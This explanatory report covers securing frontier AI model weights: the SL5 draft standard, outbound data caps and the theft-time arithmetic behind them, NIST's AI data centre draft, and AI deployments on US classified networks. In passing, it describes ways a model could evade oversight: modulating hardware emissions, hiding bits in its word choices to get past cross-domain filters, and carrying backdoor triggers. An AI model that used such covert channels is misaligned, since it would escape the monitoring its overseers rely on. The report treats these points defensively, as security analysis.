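| People inside | One cleared person may work alone | At least two authorised people |
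| Radio shielding | Depends on the site | Required for every Red Zone, plus shielded racks for covered models |
| Approval | A government accrediting official | The company's own security chief or site security manager |

The racks must reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, on top of the room's shielding. One stated reason is that an advanced model might deliberately vary the hardware's electromagnetic emissions to send messages out. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. The draft's approval requirements are weaker than those in the SCIF rules because the company certifies itself.

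### The cap on outgoing data

Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, even if an intruder takes over every server inside and evades every alarm. Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). An upload limit is relatively simple to enforce, and it makes weights slow to steal because they are very large compared with most things a spy might take.

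The time to steal a model is:

seconds = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

The draft sets no threshold, so the figures here are only illustrations. A model with one trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or 2 terabytes, though a thief could compress it first.

| Outbound rate | 16 bits per parameter | 4 bits | 1.15 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 19 minutes |
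| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 13 days |
| 63 kilobits a second | 8 years | 2 years | 7 months |

If the thief compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a cap of about 63 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem, makes the theft take two years.

Models can be compressed below 4 bits per parameter. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained it briefly. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A thief can accept the retraining, whereas a company serving customers needs a compressed model that works immediately. A larger model lost 22 points at 1.52 bits, but it got much less retraining. Nobody has shown publicly how far a trillion-parameter model can be compressed, so a cautious agency should assume well under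 4 bits. At 1.15 bits, the cap would have to be about 18 kilobits a second for stealing such a model to take two years.

A long theft helps the defenders only if they might notice it, or if the model is out of date by the end. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a thief would complete a two-year theft unnoticed 48 percent of the time:

0.999⁷³⁰ ≈ 0.48

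With a 1 percent daily chance, the figure falls below 0.1 percent. The cap therefore needs good monitoring. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request, so that a thief inside the enclave also needs someone outside to keep sending requests.

### What the cap permits

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts uncompressed text at about 17 bits per token. A cap of 63 kilobits per second therefore allows about 3,500 to 4,000 tokens per second, depending on the encoding.

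| Use | What it needs | Under a 63-kilobit cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 analysts, each getting 20 answers of 500 tokens in an eight-hour day | About 3,500 tokens a second | Just fits, with queues at busy times |
| A public chatbot with a million users, each getting 10 such answers a day | About 58,000 tokens a second | 15 times too much |
| One picture of 1.5 megabytes | 12 million bits | Takes about 3 minutes |
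| One live voice conversation | 128 kilobits a second | Twice the cap |
| Training one model in two enclaves | 1.6 × 10¹³ bits for each uncompressed exchange | 8 years per exchange |

Under a cap on outgoing data, a text assistant for a large agency is feasible but a mass-market service is not. One commenter on Greenblatt's proposal thought it reasonably likely that an AI company's normal output from its best model is about the same total size as the weights. If so, a cap that lets the company serve its customers would also let the weights out in a similar length of time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

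Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some distributed training might work if couriers carried updates between sites once a day. Most current methods exchange updates far more often, so the rule would probably keep each training run in one building.

Defenders can also use compression to fit more legitimate text under the cap. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to shrink AI-written text to 18 percent of its uncompressed size, or 9 percent with versions of the model tuned to each topic. At 9 percent, about 12,000 tokens a second would fit under even the stricter 18-kilobit cap, more than three times what the 10,000 analysts need. The receiving side needs the same compression model, which is small enough to run outside the enclave. The cap therefore looks practical for text, even if thieves become much better at compressing weights.

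The enclave can also send less by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining many results into one, or sending only a plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. Rinberg and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which a small model outside asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions. The answers, ten bits in total, let the small model solve between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that only stronger models had solved. But the large model had the correct solutions when it answered, and on the easier tests the small model did nearly as well answering its own questions, so the method isn't yet a substitute for normal answers.

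Audit records count against the cap if they leave the enclave. Sending an encrypted copy of every answer to an outside archive would at least double the outbound traffic, and nobody inspecting that traffic could tell whether it contained answers or model weights, so an agency should keep the archive inside the enclave.

### What the cap doesn't protect

A page of plain text takes about 24,000 bits, so an intruder could send out more than two pages a second under the 63-kilobit cap, or over 200,000 pages a day. The cap therefore gives almost no protection to the classified files that an agency's model reads, which depend instead on access rules, monitoring and the air gap.

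It doesn't protect research secrets either. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said such a secret may be just a couple of lines of code.

An attacker might also train an imitation on the model's answers. A commenter on Hacker News raised this objection to the SL5 project in January 2026, calling it an "unwinnable game" because attackers always have indirect access by using the model. Luis Cosio, one of the draft's authors, replied that part of the work is moving away from the assumption that people will always have unrestricted access to models. He described prototypes in which people would reach a model only through very narrow, monitored channels. This is a good answer for a model with a few thousand known users, but it doesn't help a company that wants to sell the same model to the public. Imitation is also less effective than the commenter suggested, since Brown and colleagues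 report that imitations usually perform much worse than the original.

### The authors' own doubts

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists problems that remained unsolved in June 2026. Several are easier for a government than for a company.

| Doubt | Company | Government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Is private vetting good enough? | Can use only records it may lawfully see, and some states limit monitoring | Can use official clearances |
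| Can anyone reliably detect hostile data? | No | No, and it handles more of it |
| Can long-distance links resist a capable state? | Must rely on commercial encryptors | Can use encryptors the NSA certifies for classified data |
| Does self-accreditation mean much? | Its own security chief approves the site | A government official can approve it |

Self-accreditation worries me more than the standard's other problems, because it is the easiest to fix and affects all the others. Under it, a security chief who reports to the company's chief executive would have to delay a valuable training run because a door was badly sealed. An outside inspector could also be wrong, but wouldn't have the same reason to overlook the door.

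Government vetting has drawbacks too. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry, that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much and that many key technical staff are not US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting foreign AI talent security without exclusion* argues that AI companies can keep hiring from abroad by adapting technology control plans, which firms in other industries have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. Such a plan includes vetting but doesn't give a company access to government intelligence about an applicant, so the government has to take part when that intelligence is needed to expose a spy.

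### Cost, speed and feasibility

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks private companies are unlikely to build SL5 facilities without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he states that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that only run trained models, and finally full-scale government-owned centers, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He says the market won't pay for this because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security.

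That sum is large, but the biggest technology companies each plan to spend more than $100 billion on capital projects in 2026. The loss of speed may be a bigger obstacle than money. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. Signed code, escorts and the ban on interactive work would slow researchers.

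Nevo and the task force both reply that they are asking for the option of SL5, not its immediate use. A company could prepare the buildings, chips and staff now and apply the strict rules only when a model becomes dangerous or valuable enough. This answers much of the objection about speed, since researchers could work normally until then. But the company would have to pay for shielding it may never need, choose chips partly for their security, vet people years in advance and recognise when to switch. If a state steals the weights during the six months of preparation, later security measures cannot recover them.

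The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Estimates of the risk therefore rest on expert judgment rather than a record of past thefts, and some critics may doubt that the threat justifies these measures. But the lack of documented thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a capable state would try to leave no trace and a victim might not announce the loss.

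Thiergart asked in 2025 whether companies could continue running models for users at all under SL5. The arithmetic above suggests they can for text and a limited number of users, and RAND's 2026 study of facilities that only run trained models reached a similarly positive conclusion. Training is much harder because it needs more outside data, more frequent code changes and many more people. Both uses also need accelerators that nobody sells yet. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still treats hardware that protects weights as work to be done, and mentions national security sites where an ordinary TEE is not enough.

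The draft has changed little since its release. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still gives the version as 0.1 after an update on 4 June, and no later version appears to be public. No company or agency appears to have announced that it is adopting the standard. Some of its measures are already in use in weaker forms. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights, both in place by May 2025. Anthropic designed those protections mainly against sophisticated attackers other than states. They therefore show that an AI company can operate with such controls, but not with a bandwidth cap as low as SL5 may require.

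## AI on US classified networks: orders, draft standards and deployments

The US government has promised its own standard for highly secure AI data centres. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear laboratories already run commercial models on classified networks, under rules written mostly for cloud computing and data in general.

### The orders and their deadlines

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends, in one short clause, data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly the attacker in RAND's SL5. It calls for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to write technical standards with industry, but sets no deadline.

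In June 2026, two presidential memoranda set deadlines. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, covers the military and intelligence use of AI. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated a week later, covers the security of national security systems, which include the computers that process classified information. It assigns much of the work to the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), whose members represent the Pentagon, ODNI, the White House budget office and the NSA.

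| Memorandum | Task | Who must do it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | A roadmap for advanced computing, including high-security AI facilities and a test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director, with the Pentagon, Energy, ODNI and the NSA | 3 September |
| NSPM-11 | A strategy that sets baseline AI security practices | ODNI, the Pentagon and the NSA | 3 October |
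| NSPM-11 | Standard methods for testing AI, including high-security systems | The Pentagon (through the NSA) and ODNI | 3 October |
| NSPM-11 | Partnerships to help AI companies protect their best models, for example by vetting staff | The Pentagon, Energy, ODNI and the NSA | 3 October |
| NSPM-12 | A report on Secret and Top Secret clouds for civilian agencies | CNSS, with four departments | 10 September |
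| NSPM-12 | A review of the 2022 policy on cloud security | CNSS | 10 September |
| NSPM-12 | A request to cloud providers for secure configurations | CNSS | 10 October |

All these dates have passed, and the White House does not appear to have published the roadmap. Officials may still have met the deadline, because NSPM-11 doesn't require them to make the roadmap public. The memorandum orders only a plan, which "should include" high-security computing facilities if Congress provides the money, although the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as driving their construction.

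NSPM-12 also leaves gaps in its coverage of cloud services. The request for secure configurations excludes clouds that support compartmented intelligence, and the CIA will negotiate with CNSS over the commercial cloud services it provides to other agencies. But under the memorandum, the NSA's director can issue an emergency directive that requires an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system. According to the National Law Review, the memorandum also covers contractors that run such systems for an agency.

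NSPM-12's effect on zero trust is less clear. It doesn't mention zero trust, but it rescinds the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security* (2022), which had extended the zero-trust requirement to national security systems. Agencies had 60 days to plan for that requirement, according to GovConWire's *Biden Memo Seeks to Improve Cybersecurity of DOD, IC National Security Systems* (2022). NSPM-12 gave CNSS 90 days to decide which directives issued under the old memorandum to keep. The Pentagon's own zero-trust program continues, with its September 2027 deadline, but a civilian agency with a classified network would have to check what CNSS kept.

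In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress also directed the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. The Pentagon was due to report its progress to Congress in June 2026.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The most concrete public result so far is NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside and contains the AI gateway, which receives prompts and routes them to servers. The computing zone runs the models, the storage zone holds weights and data, and administrators control everything from the management zone. The draft also describes 14 threats and challenges.

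| Threat or challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Scale | One failed server halts a training run that takes weeks |
| Data quality and origin | Someone poisons the training data |
| Compliance and audit | An operator can't show that a model hasn't memorised protected data |
| Virtual environments | An intruder escapes from a container and reaches the host |
| Denial of service | An attacker sends prompts that take a lot of computing to answer |
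| Attacks through prompts | A rival trains an imitation on the model's answers |
| Supply chain | A software package or a ready-made model contains malicious code |
| Shared hardware | One customer's data leaks to another |
| Insiders | An administrator, or an AI agent, misuses its access |
| Silent data corruption | A faulty chip gives a wrong result and no error |
| New and AI-powered attacks | Attackers exploit a flaw soon after its disclosure |
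| Training across several sites | Someone intercepts the traffic between them |
| Firmware | An intruder takes over a baseboard management controller |
| Accelerators | A GPU still holds the last user's data |

Silent data corruption needs no attacker. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and later get an occasional sum wrong. Suppose 1 GPU in 1,000 has such a defect. The chance that a hall with 1,440 GPUs has at least one is:

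1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 76%

Attestation would not flag that GPU, because its firmware and keys are genuine. The remedies are to screen chips regularly and to repeat important calculations on different hardware. An attacker can deliberately cause a similar error with a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads one part of memory so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Researchers have used this on a GPU to make a model much less accurate.

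The three-party "trust dilemma" described in the section on shared hardware fits classified work well. An agency wants to hide its prompts from the cloud provider, the AI company wants to hide its weights from both, and the provider has to protect its building from whatever the other two run there. Confidential computing can help the agency and the AI company, but it makes the provider's position slightly worse because the provider can no longer see what is running.

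Guo and Tomlinson make six recommendations:

1. Strengthen the access zone. The gateway should log every query and answer, and an AI guardrail should screen prompts before the model gets them.
2. Monitor who uses which data and models, and how programs inside the data centre communicate.
3. Combine zero trust with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing.
4. Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
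5. Design work to survive faults. If a server fails during training, for example, the others can repeat only the lost part of the step.
6. Build in security and continuous verification from the start.

The first and third are in tension because a gateway has to read the prompts it screens. An agency can have both if the gateway runs inside a TEE, but the draft doesn't resolve this.

Some of the draft's claims are too strong. It states that zero trust prevents theft of the model even if one component is compromised, but that isn't true if the component is the control plane. It also presents confidential computing as protection against the data centre's operators, but TEE.fail showed that it doesn't protect against operators who can open the server.

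The NIST draft is groundwork for the standards the Action Plan calls for, although *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as implementing that call. The draft has no ranking of attackers and no pass mark, so nobody could use it to show that a building can resist a capable state. It suggests that high-security sites may limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, as the SL5 draft does, but doesn't propose a figure. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to related work.

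The comment period ended on 25 September 2026, according to Guo and Tomlinson's page at NIST, which lists no later version. NSPM-12 may make the final text matter more to classified systems. By law, NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems without approval from the officials in charge of them, but NSPM-12 now makes relevant NIST standards the minimum for those systems unless CNSS decides otherwise. Lawyers could still argue over whether a list of recommendations counts as a standard.

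Existing standards don't easily fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys the most widely used ones, including NIST's control catalogue, to find where their assumptions about architecture and visibility fail for AI.

### Impact Levels and top-secret clouds

For now, the Pentagon approves cloud services, including AI, by Impact Level. The level depends on how sensitive the information is.

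| Level | Information | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-risk | Commercial cloud |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs | Stricter controls, limits on who may administer the service |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Stronger separation from customers outside government |
| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | A separate cloud on the Secret network, run by cleared staff |

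The official scale stops there. The Pentagon also uses "IL7", which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term, for networks above Secret.

Impact Levels and RAND security levels measure different things. IL6 approval means a service meets the Pentagon's conditions for holding Secret data. It doesn't show how hard it would be for a foreign state to steal the model's weights, because Impact Levels are meant to protect the government's information, not the supplier's.

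Top-secret clouds are older than the AI boom. Amazon opened one for the CIA in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle have since won approval for their own. They use much the same software as the companies' commercial clouds, but cleared staff run them and they have no connection to the internet. New services usually arrive later than on the commercial side because each one has to be moved onto the isolated network and approved again.

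### Carrying a model across an air gap

An ordinary customer gets a new model when the supplier changes it on a server. On an air-gapped network, someone has to bring in the file. Procedures vary and agencies rarely publish them, but a careful one would look something like this:

1. The supplier lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the list.
2. The agency downloads the release to an isolated unclassified machine, checks the signature and hashes, and scans the files for malicious code.
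3. It converts the weights to a format that holds only numbers, then runs a fixed set of test questions.
4. It sends the files in through a one-way link, or two people carry them in on an encrypted drive.
5. Staff inside recompute the hashes and compare them with a list that arrived by another route.
6. They repeat the test questions, try the model on a few users, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

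A one-way link, or data diode, has a light source on the outside and only a light sensor on the inside, so no data can travel back along it. The receiver can't request lost data, so the sender has to include extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. At 1 gigabit a second, the 2-terabyte model from the SL5 example would take about 4.4 hours to transfer. Bandwidth is therefore a minor problem for inbound transfers, and most of the delay comes from testing and approval.

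If a supplier releases a new model version every two months and each takes three months to reach the classified network, analysts always use a model that is three to five months old. Software patches can't wait that long, because an attacker already inside the network could exploit a known flaw in the model server. The agency should give small signed patches a faster route than new models.

### What a cross-domain solution checks

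Sometimes data has to move regularly between two networks, for example when an analyst on the Top Secret network wants to send a Secret answer to a colleague on the Secret one. A cross-domain solution handles such transfers. Under NSPM-12, the NSA's director sets the requirements for these devices through CNSS and tests products before approving them. A typical device passes each file through a series of filters:

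| Filter | A model moving up | An answer moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Does it come from the approved staging machine? | May this user send to that network? |
| Type | Is it really a weights file? | Is it plain text? |
| Structure | Do the arrays have the sizes the file declares? | Is it within the length limit? |
| Label | Is it unclassified? | Is it no higher than Secret? |
| Content | Does it match known malware? | Does it contain forbidden words, such as compartment names? |
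| Rebuilding | Copy the numbers into a new file | Copy the visible text into a new file, which drops hidden data |
| Human review | An official approves the release | A reviewer reads anything suspicious |

The NSA's "Raise the Bar" guidelines require redundant, independently designed filters that always run and cannot be bypassed. The redundancy and independence requirements resemble the SL5 draft's rule of two encryptors from different makers.

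Filters work best on simple data in a fixed format, such as a ship's position. Model weights also have a fixed format, but no filter can detect whether a trillion valid numbers form a model that misbehaves when it reads a certain phrase. Text going down is hard to filter because a tampered model could hide messages in its choice of words. If an answer has 20 sentences and the model can word each in two equally natural ways, the answer can carry 20 hidden bits. That allows about a million (2²⁰) possible messages, enough to mark one square on a map of 1,000 by 1,000, and every word would pass the filters. An agency can have a second model rewrite outgoing answers, which would scramble much of the code, or send down only short answers in a fixed format.

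### Four deployments

In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that, after 18 months of work, it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. This was about 14 months after GPT-4's public release in March 2023 and less than two weeks before OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o. The model was "static", meaning it could read an analyst's files but did not learn from them. Its weights therefore did not take on the files' classification, as they would have if the model had been trained on them.

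OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that includes its Gemini models and never has to connect to Google or the internet. The US government has approved this version for Secret and Top Secret work.

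The Pentagon's agreements are the largest of the four. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will bring AI to its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that when the department announced the agreements in May 2026, some companies had contracts and others were still working out details.

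| | Microsoft's GPT-4 (2024) | OpenAI at Los Alamos | Google's air-gapped cloud | Pentagon agreements (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No internet connection | Classified laboratory network | No connection to Google or the internet | IL6 and IL7 networks |
| Hardware | A rebuilt AI supercomputer in Iowa | 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, plus ordinary processors | Includes NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing | Not public |
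| Updates | Not public | Not public | Someone brings in packages from outside | Not public |
| Operator | Microsoft | The laboratory | The customer, Google or a partner | Varies |

Who has to be trusted depends mostly on who operates the system. Los Alamos runs Venado with its own cleared staff, so OpenAI depends on the laboratory to protect its model weights. Agencies using Microsoft's cloud had to trust the company's administrators not to access their prompts, unless confidential computing or a similar control prevented it.

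Public information doesn't show whether any of these sites checks attestation before releasing a model's key, how they separate compartments, or how they performed in red-team tests. There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, but outsiders then can't tell a well-protected site from one that only has the right accreditation. Inspectors general or GAO auditors with clearances could examine the security and publish only a grade. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raises a related concern about what the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

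### When the supplier changes

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) is a rare public account of replacing a model on these networks. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing use for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 2026. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

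NSPM-11, which followed the dispute, requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An air-gapped network largely meets this requirement because the supplier has no connection through which to disable or alter the model, provided that the software doesn't need to renew a licence online. The supplier can still refuse to deliver the next version, and a contract may not be much help if the company is willing to go to court. Keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready is a better safeguard, although every extra model means more weights to protect and more software to examine.

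The same memorandum directs agencies to bring in the newest models quickly from several vendors. Each new model has to go through the import steps above, so the same staff will have to work quickly while scrutinizing each model.

Restrictions also make approved tools less useful. The Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil portal, which already offered Gemini, has added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), both with IL5 accreditation (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid AI account at home could do the work of four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil doesn't let users build agents or connect it to their email. Those limits remove much of the danger from prompt injection. But if approved tools fall too far behind, some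 people will be tempted to do sensitive work on private accounts, where none of the agency's checks apply.

### NVIDIA's design and Germany's cloud

In October 2025 NVIDIA announced the AI Factory for Government, a reference design that combines its GPUs, networking and software for agencies that want to run AI on their own premises or partly in a cloud. A tested combination could save an agency months of engineering. But the design is a vendor's proposal, and an agency that follows it must still get its own system accredited. The agency would also depend on NVIDIA for the accelerators, the network and the reference values that attestation uses. It could reduce that dependence by requiring roots of trust from two vendors, as Apple does on Google's servers.

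A US ally can buy American cloud technology and run it itself, as Germany plans to do. In 2025 BWI, the state-owned company that runs the German armed forces' computing, ordered two physically separate installations of Google's air-gapped cloud for its own data centres, due by the end of 2027. BWI's staff will operate them, so neither Google nor the US government should have a connection that would let them read data or shut the system down. BWI will still need software updates from Google. If the US government blocked those updates, the cloud would keep running, but BWI would have to find another way to fix newly discovered flaws.
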